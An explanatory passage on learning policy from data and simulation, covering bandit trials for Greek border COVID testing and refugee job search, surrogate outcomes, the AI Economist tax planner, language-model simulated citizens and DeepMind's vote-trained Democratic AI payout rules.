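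The employment office could make the same mistake. Suppose it adopts the winning rule, which reserves the programme for high-need people, and defines high need as six months out of work. Someone in their fifth month then has a reason to turn down a poor job and wait to qualify, which the rules allow. In the records, 60 per cent of low-need people found work without the programme, but that was when they had nothing to gain by waiting. If that figure falls to 50 per cent, overall employment is 45 per cent instead of the predicted 50. After subtracting the cost of the places, the score is 37.5, below the 40 for having no programme.

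A large programme can also change the market around it. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a French trial that varied the share of jobseekers who got help in each area. Part of the benefit came from helped jobseekers taking jobs that those without help would otherwise have got. Records from a small pilot would not have shown this effect.

According to Opocher, the standard theory of learning from records assumes that the population in the data is the same as the one the decision will affect. This assumption is reasonable for a small change to a parking charge but poor for an announced, permanent change to pensions. Some researchers therefore simulate people who adapt to the rules. Another option is to try the rule on real people, which at least captures the reactions that appear during the trial.

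### Learning by trial

A bandit algorithm chooses between options again and again and shifts towards those that work. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine: a gambler facing several machines has to spend coins to learn which one pays best. Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, works like this for an office choosing between a cash grant and advice:

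1. For each option, the algorithm keeps a record of how plausible every success rate is. At the start, all rates from 0 to 100 per cent are equally plausible.
2. When a jobseeker arrives, it draws one plausible rate at random for each option.
3. It gives the jobseeker the option with the higher draw.
4. When the result comes in, it updates the plausible rates for that option.
5. It repeats the process with the next jobseeker.

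Suppose ten people received cash and ten received advice, and four in the cash group and two in the advice group found work. The chance that cash is better is about 82 per cent, so the next person gets cash with that probability. The remaining 18 per cent chance of getting advice is exploration, in case advice did worse only through bad luck. If advice keeps doing worse, its share shrinks towards zero.

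This removes the confounding in the office's files, because the algorithm sets the odds itself and can record them for later weighting. An ordinary randomised trial has the same advantage, but it keeps giving half the people the worse option until the end. A bandit, however, produces weaker evidence about the options it drops.

### Border tests in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with far fewer COVID-19 tests than visitors. From 6 August to 1 November, a bandit system called Eva selected which travelers to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how they built and ran it.

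Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving. Once a week, Eva sorted travellers into types, in practice countries and particularly risky regions within them. Each day it estimated the infection rate of each type from recent tests. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so it pooled information across types to keep a single case from changing an estimate too much. It then gave each type a risk score, which was higher if the estimated rate was higher or less certain, and used the scores to allocate each port's tests. Because laboratories took up to two days to return results, Eva also allowed for pending tests, so that it wouldn't keep allocating tests to the same uncertain type before the results came back.

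In August and September, Eva handled about 42,000 forms a day and tested roughly 17 per cent of arriving households. Some tests went to types with moderate estimated risk. If Eva had tested only the riskiest types, within days it would have had no recent results for the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak, though officials could easily have seen the moderate-risk tests as waste.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that in those two months Eva caught 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. It caught 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on the case, death or positivity rates of each traveller's country. In October, when fewer people arrived and Eva could test a larger share of them, it caught 1.36 times as many as random testing would have. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the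 same peak-season figures for the version published in *Nature*.

The people who built Eva estimated these ratios by inverse-probability weighting of its records. No port switched to random testing for comparison. The method is better justified here than in most datasets, though, because Eva chose travellers by type alone and the team knew how many of each type it had tested.

The records also cast doubt on the use of public statistics to set border rules, which was the practice in most of Europe. The team checked whether those statistics could identify the countries whose travellers had an infection rate above 0.5 per cent. Four prediction models scored between 0.50 and 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

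Eva also suggested which countries Greece should "grey-list", but people made the final decision on all ten that were listed. Travellers from a grey-listed country had to show a negative test before arrival. This requirement cut travel from the country by about 39 per cent, so officials had to weigh infections against lost tourist income. The designers could in theory have set the best cut-off for grey-listing, but they found it hard to get officials to state how much tourist income they would give up to prevent infections. Officials preferred to keep some flexibility. The objective for testing was much easier to agree on, since nobody wanted to miss infected travellers.

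### Job search in Jordan

In 2019, researchers and the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran a bandit trial with 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians who were looking for work. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Quinn, Caria and colleagues, 2020) describes the four options: a cash grant of 65 dinars (about $92), information about interviews and workers' rights, a job-search planner with text reminders, and a control group that got only the flyer and four dinars that everyone received.

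The researchers divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience. For the first six weeks every option had a 25 per cent chance. After that, a person's chance of getting option d was

(1 − γ) × p + γ/k

where p is the probability that d is the best option for that person's group, k is the number of options, and γ is the share of places given out by equal lottery. With γ at 0.2 and k at 4, every option kept at least a 5 per cent chance. Without this floor the algorithm might have abandoned an option early, and the researchers would have learned little about it. The algorithm learned from one question, which an interviewer asked by phone six weeks after the help: did the person have a wage job?

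At six weeks, about 5 per cent of the control group had work, and no form of help made a clear difference. The algorithm gave the planner higher odds at first and lower odds later, and finished with similar odds for all four options. Adapting the odds raised employment by an estimated 0.2 percentage points compared with an equal lottery.

Longer interviews gave different results. Two months after the help, cash had raised the share of Syrians in work by 5.2 percentage points above the control group's 9.1 per cent. After four months, the gain was 3.8 points above the control group's 5.2 per cent, and earnings were about 65 per cent higher. The published version, *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), reports a four-month gain of 3.6 points. Cash didn't raise employment among Jordanians, although by the end the algorithm was giving it to almost 60 per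 cent of the Jordanian women with little schooling and no work experience.

Quinn and colleagues doubt that the effect simply took more than six weeks to appear. The six-week caller was a stranger, whereas the later interviewers had met the participants before. Many refugees work informally, and the researchers think they were more willing to admit it to someone they knew. The control group's figures support this. Among Syrians who got no help, reported employment rose from 2.7 per cent at six weeks to 9.1 per cent at two months, then fell to 5.2 per cent, which is hard to explain by changes in the job market alone.

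Before the trial, the researchers also asked 20 of the aid organisation's staff to forecast the results. The staff in Jordan were far too optimistic, typically expecting 20 per cent of cash recipients to have jobs at six weeks. But both they and senior colleagues in New York expected cash to work best. They were right about Syrians, for whom the algorithm failed to identify cash as the best option even after months of data.

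### Surrogate outcomes

If the algorithm had waited for four-month results, it would have learned nothing until June, four months into a trial that stopped enrolling people in November. The six-week question was a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a later result. Eva also relied on a surrogate outcome, counting infections caught at the border when Greece's goal was to reduce illness.

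To use a surrogate, researchers first need older records that contain both the early and the late result. Suppose these show that 70 per cent of people with a job at six months also have one at five years, compared with 30 per cent of those without. If a new programme raises six-month employment from 40 to 50 per cent, predicted five-year employment rises from 46 per cent (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30) to 50 per cent. The government gets this estimate four and a half years before it could measure five-year employment directly.

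Early measurements can predict a programme's long-term effects well. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues combined several of them into a single index and tested it on GAIN. At one site, employment in the first year and a half predicted the programme's effect over nine years quite closely.

The 50 per cent prediction holds only if the programme affects later employment entirely through six-month employment, and if six-month employment still predicts later employment as it did in the older records. If the programme instead pushes people into temporary jobs that don't improve their prospects, they have the same 30 per cent chance of work after five years as the unemployed, and the real gain is zero. David Autor and Susan Houseman found something similar in Detroit in 2010. Placing welfare recipients directly with employers raised their later earnings, but placing them with temporary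 agencies didn't and may have lowered them. A system rewarded for six-month employment would treat the two kinds of job as equal and favour whichever was easier to arrange, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

A surrogate can also undervalue a good programme. People on a training course have less time to look for work, so employment may not rise until well after the course ends. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes in 2018 and found that average effects were close to zero in the short run and larger after two or three years. A bandit that learned from six-week results would probably drop training before its benefits appeared. Keeping a few people on every option and checking their outcomes years later would reveal the mistake, but too late to help most of the people who had missed the training.

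### Which decisions suit this kind of learning

Border testing suited a bandit algorithm unusually well because tens of thousands of similar travellers arrived every day, results came back within two days, and a poor choice of whom to test wasted only one test.

Most national decisions have too few similar cases to learn from in this way. To detect a rise in employment from 5 to 9 per cent reliably, researchers need about 630 people who got help and as many who didn't. If each of the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, reformed its pensions every five years, it would take more than 160 years to collect 1,260 reforms, and those reforms still wouldn't be similar.

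The system can't improve until results arrive, so quick results matter. Surrogates, which are early measures used in place of the real goal, help only where older records link them to that goal. Few such records exist for wars or constitutional reforms.

Exploration means making some mistakes on purpose, so it matters whether they can be undone. The researchers in Jordan kept offering options that looked poor, but for each person this cost at most $92 and wasted some effort. A government couldn't justify giving a random tenth of its citizens a later pension age to see how they are doing at eighty.

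Large reforms contain smaller decisions that a government can test. In the late 1990s Mexico introduced Progresa, a programme of cash grants for poor families, and used a lottery to decide which of 506 villages got the money first. Comparing these villages with the ones that had to wait gave good evidence that the grants kept children in school. It couldn't show whether the villages would have been better off if the government had spent the money on roads.

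## Training a planner in a simulated economy

Several research teams have built small simulated economies and trained a system, called the planner, to set taxes in them. The planner can try thousands of tax schedules on simulated workers, which no government could do with its citizens, and a bad schedule wastes only computing time. However, a schedule that suits simulated workers may not suit real ones.

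### Four workers and a tax office

The best-known planner is the AI Economist, built by researchers at Harvard and the software company Salesforce. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which four workers gather wood and stone on a 25-by-25 grid, trade them for coins and build houses. Each house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. A larger version has ten workers. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten equal tax years.

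Moving, gathering, trading and building all cost labour. Each worker learns to maximise

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the labour spent so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. Suppose η is 0.5. A house that pays 21 coins is then worth 2 units of labour to a worker who holds 100 coins, and about 1 unit to a worker who holds 400. If tax takes half the payment, the house is worth only about 1 unit to the poorer worker too. If building it costs 1.5 units, that worker stops building.

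At the start of each year, the planner picks a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five points. This allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The simulator shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's usual objective is equality × productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and

equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

for N workers. If four workers hold 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, the Gini coefficient is 0.5, equality is one third, and the score is about 67. Suppose taxes change the holdings to 30, 35, 40 and 75. Total output falls by a tenth, but equality rises to 0.74 and the score doubles to 133. By this measure, a perfectly equal economy with 67 coins is as good as the original one with 200, so the objective favours heavy redistribution from the start.

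Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on an objective they call utilitarian. It weights each worker's utility by 1/C, where C is the number of coins the worker has, rather than simply adding up the utilities. A worker with 30 coins therefore counts ten times as much as one with 300.

### Learning on two levels

The workers and the planner learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. Each change in tax rates changes what a worker gains from building a house. The planner judges a rate by how the workers respond, but half-trained workers respond badly to any rate. If the planner tries very high rates early on, the workers may learn to do nothing, and then no rate produces any income.

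Zheng and colleagues stabilised training with a curriculum, starting with an easy problem and making it harder. For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and labour costs rose gradually. Without this gradual rise, an untrained worker would learn to stand still, because most actions take labour and few earn anything. Training then continued for another billion steps with taxes, and the cap on the highest tax rate was raised over time.

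The planner also began by choosing almost at random, so that the workers met every kind of schedule. To encourage this, the researchers added a bonus proportional to the entropy of the planner's choices, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. For one bracket, entropy is about 3.1 if the planner picks evenly among its 22 options (21 rates, or no change) and 0 if it always picks the same one. As the researchers shrank the bonus, the planner began to favour rates that raised its score. When they shrank it too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

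Another remedy is to have the planner learn more slowly than the simulated players. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes training in nested loops, in which the players adapt quickly to one set of rules and the planner changes the rules only after seeing many batches of players.

### Results against the Saez formula

The first check used an economy for which economists already know the best taxes. A hundred workers each chose once how long to work. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived the best marginal rate at each income z in such an economy:

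rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight that the social welfare function gives to people who earn more than z, relative to the average. The number a is larger when few people earn much more than z. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep rises by 1 per cent. In 2011, Peter Diamond and Saez set G to 0, a to 1.5 and e to 0.25 for the highest American incomes, which gives a rate of 73 per cent. The planner learned nearly the same schedule without using the formula, and reached nearly the same welfare.

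Nobody knows the best taxes for the house-building world. On one map with four workers, the learned taxes beat the Saez formula by 8 per cent on weighted utility and by 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

The formula did worse because it ignores how one worker's response to a tax affects other workers' incomes. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the best builder bought less wood and stone. The two least skilled workers then earned less, although their incomes never reached that bracket. A standard estimate from the workers' incomes put e at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with e at about 3. The researchers used the higher value, so the comparison was fair. With the American values for G and a, raising e from 0.87 to 3 would cut the top rate from 43 to 18 per cent.

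Real markets have such knock-on effects too, but in a world of four workers one builder's purchases can change the price of wood. This may be why the gain in weighted utility was smaller with ten workers, though two small worlds are too few to establish a trend. It's hard to guess how much of the gain would remain with ten million workers.

The learned schedules also depended on the map. In one set of runs, the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84 if the two most skilled workers started in the half of the map that had wood, and at higher rates if they started in the other half. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts, but concede that nobody can explain the schedules intuitively. A finance ministry would have to model many such details of its own economy accurately before it could rely on a schedule learned this way.

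### Tax gaming and very high rates

The highest earners, who were builders, learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years, although nobody had programmed them to. For example, under a schedule that takes 60 per cent of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20 per cent of anything above that, a builder who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax. Earning nothing in the first year and 200 in the second reduces the tax to 80. The builders didn't do this under a copy of the American federal schedule, whose rates rise with income, so that an uneven income attracts more tax. The planner's schedule lost revenue to this avoidance but still collected more than the other schedules.

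Tacchetti and colleagues, who include David Parkes, one of the AI Economist's designers, call the tax rates in the original study regressive and politically unpalatable. They put the marginal rates above 50 per cent at every income and as high as 80 per cent for low earners. Zheng and colleagues describe their 2022 schedule as neither progressive nor regressive, with the highest average rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins.

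A high marginal rate on low earners doesn't necessarily make them poorer, because in the simulation they get back more than they pay. Real benefit systems work similarly. A British worker on Universal Credit loses 55p of benefit for each extra pound of take-home pay above any allowance. But a rate of 80 per cent leaves people little reason to work more, so a government would need good evidence about how they would respond.

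### The test with human players

The first version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) included some evidence of this kind. The researchers recruited Americans on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to play five-minute games in groups of four, for pay that averaged about $20 an hour. The players faced one fixed tax schedule that a planner had learned, with the income thresholds divided by three because people produced less than the simulated workers.

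The learned tax schedule scored clearly higher than no taxes on the product of equality and productivity, and about the same as the Saez and American schedules. It beat all three on weighted utility. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal", and the 2022 version of the paper omits them.

The test has two further weaknesses. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't make a usable trading screen, and trade was the main reason the planner had beaten the Saez formula in simulation. They also dropped 14 of the 125 games because output was very low, which they attributed to bad connections and idle players. But a tax that discourages work would also lower output, so dropping those games could have made such a tax look better than it was.

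People also behaved in ways the simulated workers hadn't. They blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and trapped each other in corners.

### Whether adaptive workers answer the Lucas critique

Zheng and colleagues claim that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", the objection that people change their behaviour when the rules change. The claim is partly right, because the simulated workers discovered how to shift income between years under the new taxes. A system trained on old tax records would have missed this.

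But the workers can adapt only in ways the simulator allows. They can't hide income, move abroad, retrain, retire early or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly says that the learned taxes rank above Saez's only for the chosen welfare function, and only if people don't respond in ways the model leaves out.

The simulator also has to get the size of each response right. Zheng and colleagues tuned their workers until incomes under American taxes roughly matched American incomes in 2018, but a match under one set of taxes is weak evidence of how workers would respond to others. If people earn 100 on average under a flat tax of 30 per cent, a simulator can match that figure with an elasticity of 0.2 or of 1. If the tax then rises to 60 per cent, the simulator predicts an average income of 89 with the lower elasticity and 57 with the higher,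 so the tax raises 54 or 34 per person. Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz concluded in 2012 that the best estimates for real taxpayers ran from 0.12 to 0.40. The house-builders' elasticity is 0.87, more than twice the top of that range.

Searching for the best schedule makes such errors worse. Suppose 1,000 schedules are equally good, and the simulator's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The schedule that looks best will, on average, look almost 10 per cent better than it is. A planner with more than a billion schedules to choose from will tend to pick ones that the simulator overestimates. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for real-world use.

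Later planners have scored higher in the same four-worker world. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) reports that its planner achieved much higher equality than a standard planner, at similar productivity. This is progress in training planners, but the simulated workers are no more realistic as models of taxpayers.

### From taxes to lockdowns

A later study moved the AI Economist from house-building to COVID-19. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it combined a standard model of an epidemic with a model of how lockdowns cause unemployment and so reduce output. The epidemic model divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. New infections each day are roughly

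β × S × I / N

where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, N is the population, and β measures how easily the disease spreads. A lockdown lowers β but costs jobs. The trained system reproduced the real pattern of strict early measures that loosened over time. It also found a plan that, in the model, kept deaths low without losing too many jobs.

This is a step towards realism, but a model of this kind needs an estimate of how many jobs a lockdown destroys, which is hard to get from 2020 data. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated that American consumer visits to businesses fell by 60 per cent that spring, and that legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. Most people stayed at home because they were afraid. A model built on the assumption that lockdowns caused all the job losses would recommend reopening too early and predict a recovery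 that wouldn't come.

Researchers have since had language models set policy in simulated epidemics. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) tests the models only in simulation, on the grounds that real-world tests are "not yet feasible".

### Language models as citizens

The house-builders begin with no knowledge and care only about coins and labour, whereas a language model has at least read a great deal of what people write about work and taxes. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a language model to play all 100 workers in a simulated economy, each with its own written description. One worker is a 32-year-old founder of a small company who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. The workers' skills follow 2023 American census data, and each worker chooses how many hours to work.

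The same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also acts as the planner, which can move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 points a year. The planner learns through its prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. The simulator adds the best results so far to the prompt, along with an instruction to explore new rates or return to ones that worked. The planner still has to learn more slowly than the workers. Welfare reached 90 per cent of the best known level with tax years of 128 steps, but only 62 per cent with tax years of 8 steps, because the workers had no time to adjust.

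The paper's summary reports an improvement over Saez-style taxes, but its detailed results show the reverse. With seven tax brackets, welfare was 93 per cent higher under the planner's schedule than under American federal rates, and 114 per cent higher under the Saez-style schedule. The researchers found the Saez-style schedule by adjusting the planner's answer, so the planner contributed to its result. The planner's gain over federal rates is less impressive than it sounds, because the welfare measure weights each worker by 1/income, an objective Congress has never adopted. *TaxAgent* (2025) does report that a language-model planner beat the Saez formula, also in simulation.

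Karten and colleagues list several limitations. Skills never change, workers adjust their hours immediately, and the descriptions match the population on each trait but only roughly on combinations of traits. The results also depend on the choice of model, and welfare reached 98 per cent of the best known level when GPT-4o replaced Llama.

The training is also circular in a way that better data wouldn't fix. The founder's prompt already contains an opinion about taxes, and in the main version a language model determines whether each worker counts as satisfied with them. The penalty for dissatisfaction can halve a worker's utility. The planner therefore learns which taxes a language model rates as satisfactory when prompted to act as a founder.

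### Checking simulated citizens against real reforms

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) ran an economy of 100 language-model agents on a map of Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome they measured, but deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any outcome. If the agents behaved like people, the choice of model shouldn't matter much, and we would expect losing their memories to change what they do.

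Comparing a simulation with history is difficult because the language model's training data may include what happened. *EconAI* (2026) added the American declaration of a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020 to its agents' prompts, and simulated unemployment rose sharply, then fell only part of the way back. The paper calls this result plausible and doesn't claim that the numbers are exact. But if the model was trained on text from after 2020, that text probably described the real rise in unemployment, so the agents may be reproducing the rise rather than predicting it.

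A less famous reform makes a better test. *S²-MAS* (2026) simulates 1,060 urban Chinese households during the tax cut of October 2018, which raised the monthly tax-free allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan, and compares their predicted and actual spending over a year. By its own account, it does not establish that these households were absent from the data used to develop the model. An annual total is also a weak test of how people respond to a reform. If a household spends 60,000 yuan a year and the tax cut adds 600, a model that ignores the tax cut is wrong by only 1 per cent.

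A sharper test would compare the model's predicted change in spending with the change a reform actually caused. In 2001 the American government sent out tax rebates in an order based on the last digits of people's Social Security numbers. Economists could therefore compare households that had received their rebate with similar ones still waiting, and found that people spent 20 to 40 per cent of the rebate on everyday goods in the first three months. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests language models against measured household responses to policies such as rebates, stimulus payments and changes in unemployment insurance.

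*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) doubts that accurate prediction can ever validate such a simulation, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other decision. This objection is right about most national reforms, which apply to everyone from the same day, but it is too strong for measures that reach people at random times, as the 2001 rebates did.

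*Economic World Model* (2026) builds a simulator that learns household behaviour from American survey data. A language model then uses the simulator to test tax and pension plans before choosing one. When the objective was GDP, this did better than asking the language model directly, both with and without an epidemic. Under the chosen pension plans, people retired later and worked more hours, but their consumption rose only modestly. The extra work raises GDP, but many of the people doing it might not consider it a gain. The gains are also simulated, so they don't show that the plans would work in the United States.

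*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using simulations like these to generate hypotheses and run a first test before field experiments, not as a substitute for them. For example, an employment office could use a simulator to narrow fifty programme designs to three, then test those three through a lottery among real jobseekers.

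## Training a planner to win people's votes

Zheng and colleagues chose their tax planner's objective themselves and trained it on simulated workers who had little in common with real ones. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to fix both problems. They trained a planner to win votes from people who had played under its rules, and it practised on simulated players that copied real ones.

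Votes spare the designers from picking a social welfare function, though they ignore how much each voter gains or loses.

### The investment game

Four people play a game of ten rounds. In every round one of them, the rich player, receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same smaller number, such as 2 or 4. (In some groups all four receive 10.) Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a payout rule divides it among the four.

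Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. The rich player contributes 5 coins and the others contribute everything they have. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it like this:

| Payout rule | Rich player's payout | Each poorer player's payout | Rich player's total, including coins kept | Rich player's total after contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
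| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Shares proportional to coins given | 8 | 3.2 | 13 | 10 |
| Shares relative to endowment | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |

Under equal shares, a player gets back 0.4 of each coin contributed, so everyone has a reason to hold back. The proportional rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin given, which rewards contributing but leaves the rich player far ahead. The endowment-relative rule bases each player's share on the fraction of their coins they give. The rich player gave half and the others gave everything, so each of the others receives twice as much as the rich player. This rule is the best of the three for the poorer players, as long as the rich player keeps contributing at a loss.

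Real players responded much as you would expect from the table. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal shares and rose under proportional shares. Under the endowment-relative rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat. To win votes, a rule has to pay the three poorer players well without discouraging the rich player from contributing.

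### How the planner learned

The researchers trained neural networks, called clones, to imitate players, using records of 4,809 games that people had played under various rules. Each clone took everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts as input and learned to predict how many coins one player would contribute next. The clones could then play any number of games under rules that no person had tried.

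The clones also needed a way to vote. In pilot games, people's votes depended mostly on their payout relative to their endowment, so the researchers set the probability that a clone prefers rule A to rule B at

1 / (1 + e^−1.4(a − b))

where a and b are the clone's total payouts under the two rules, each divided by its endowment for one round. A lead of 1 gives A an 80 per cent chance of the vote. A player who receives 2 coins a round reaches that lead with 2 extra coins over the whole game, while the rich player needs 10. An extra coin therefore counts five times as much towards a poorer player's vote, and any planner that maximises these votes will lean towards the poor.

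The lean had some basis in how people voted, but the formula was incomplete. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the final experiments against the proportional and endowment-relative rules, the plain number of coins people received predicted votes at least as reliably as the number relative to their endowment.

Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the planner to divide the fund in whatever way won the most votes from the clones. Its opponent was the endowment-relative rule, which had beaten a range of other rules in a simulated tournament. Training took 10,000 updates, each based on 1,024 simulated games, half of them under the opponent's rule. The researchers then tried the planner's rule on new people, added those games to the records and repeated the cycle.

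In the final tests, new groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted. The vote affected how much real money players earned, because each group then played a few more rounds under one of the two rules. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's four votes. This is the random dictatorship again, so nobody had a reason to misreport their preference.

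### What people voted for

The learned rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against proportional shares and 54.5 per cent against endowment-relative shares. The narrow lead over the last of these needs a closer look. The preprint gives people's votes for each set of endowments, along with the clones' predictions:

| Endowments | Votes for the learned rule over the endowment-relative rule | Clones' prediction |
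|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal groups, where the learned rule won 47.4 per cent of the vote, and report no reliable difference. In the most unequal group alone, most people voted for the older rule. Most of the learned rule's overall lead comes from the groups in which everyone had 10 coins. Without those groups, its share in the preprint's counts falls to about 51 per cent, so among unequal groups the learned rule roughly matched a rule that political philosophers already knew.

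The learned rule resembled the endowment-relative one, except that players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. That penalty gave the rich player a stronger reason to contribute. The rule combined a left-wing concern for unequal starting points with a right-wing dislike of free riders.

The researchers also tested the rule against human referees. They recruited 61 people who had played before, trained them for up to an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, new players gave the learned rule 62.4 per cent of their votes (63.3 per cent in the preprint). The referees were reluctant to give the rich player very little, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing generously. Players didn't know which referee was human, and the researchers slowed the planner's decisions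 so that players couldn't identify it by its speed.

The referees could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds, which the planner couldn't. But each referee had practised on only three full games and a short refresher, while the planner had practised on millions of games. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can find a popular rule than that people are bad at finding one, especially since a parliament would have more than an hour to do it.

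### Why copying real players helped

Cloning requires thousands of paid players, so it would be cheaper to simulate rational ones. Koster and colleagues also tried this, using simulated players that were given the exact payout rule. In each round, each player adjusted its contribution in whichever direction would raise its own income if the others kept theirs the same.

A planner trained on these players learned to give nearly everything to the three poorer ones when endowments were unequal. When real people played under this rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing and the poorer players lost out as well, although the rule had seemed sure to win three of the four votes. In the example above, the poorer players would get 5.9 coins each if they received the whole fund of 17.6. Once the rich player contributes nothing, the fund is only 9.6 coins and they get 3.2 each.

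Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on clones of real players. The two rules did about equally well when everyone had the same endowment, so training on clones helped mainly when players' interests conflicted. This is a reason for caution about simulated economies like the AI Economist, whose workers also maximise their own utility.

The clones were better at predicting winners than margins. They predicted that the learned rule would beat the three familiar rules under all five sets of endowments, and it won 14 of the 15 contests. But their predicted vote shares were off by as much as 13 percentage points, which would matter a great deal when choosing between two rules with nearly equal support.

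### Starting from a random rule

Democratic AI needed a strong rule to train against, and thousands of games played under rules that researchers had devised. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, developed a version for the same game that needs neither. It starts with an untrained planner, which divides the fund more or less at random, and improves it in cycles:

1. Groups of four play two games under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred.
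2. The researchers train clones on all the contributions and votes collected so far.
3. The planner competes for the clones' votes against a copy of itself, and changes its rule to win more of them.
4. New groups play under the improved rule, and the cycle begins again.

Both games in the first step use the same rule, but they play out differently, so people can still prefer one to the other. If the rich player contributes more in the second game and the others vote for it, the clones learn to vote for games with generous rich players. The planner can then look for a rule that produces more such games.

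After seven cycles, new versions of the rule no longer won noticeably more simulated votes than old ones. By then, the planner had become much stricter. In one case with endowments of 10, 8, 8 and 8 coins, the rich player gave nothing and the others gave 2 coins each. The fourth version of the rule paid the rich player about 17 per cent of the fund, and the seventh paid 6 per cent.

The final rule was similar to Democratic AI's, though the researchers used only 1,242 games instead of 4,809. It won 54.3 per cent of new players' votes against the endowment-relative rule, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study cost about $40,000, which is little for a government, but a study of a real tax system would need far more than four players at a time.

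Balaguer and colleagues also measured how quickly the clones went out of date. Clones trained on the first two cycles predicted contributions in the fourth with about 23 per cent more error than clones whose training included the fourth, and clones trained on three cycles had 14 per cent more. The researchers conclude that people changed their behaviour as the rule changed, which is a small-scale example of the Lucas critique. But the figures probably exaggerate the change, because the earlier clones were trained on fewer games and the comparison clones were trained on some of the games they were predicting.

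### Maximising income instead of votes

Several of the same researchers later trained a planner to maximise the players' total income, regardless of what the players thought of its rule. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a game that resembles managing a fishery. A common pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. In each of 40 rounds, the planner hands out some or all of the pool to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest, which then grows by 40 per cent. If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players can keep about 57 between them and still refill the pool. If one player keeps everything while the other three return their usual share, the pool drops to 150.

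The simplest rules failed. When the planner gave everyone an equal share, people kept too much, and only 5 per cent of games reached the last round. When it gave shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, 60 per cent of games reached the end, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so had nothing to return and was permanently excluded.

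The trained planner avoided both outcomes. It cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. Players' total income was about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules, and the Gini coefficient fell from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2. Equality was not part of the planner's objective, but in this game excluding players also meant losing their future contributions.

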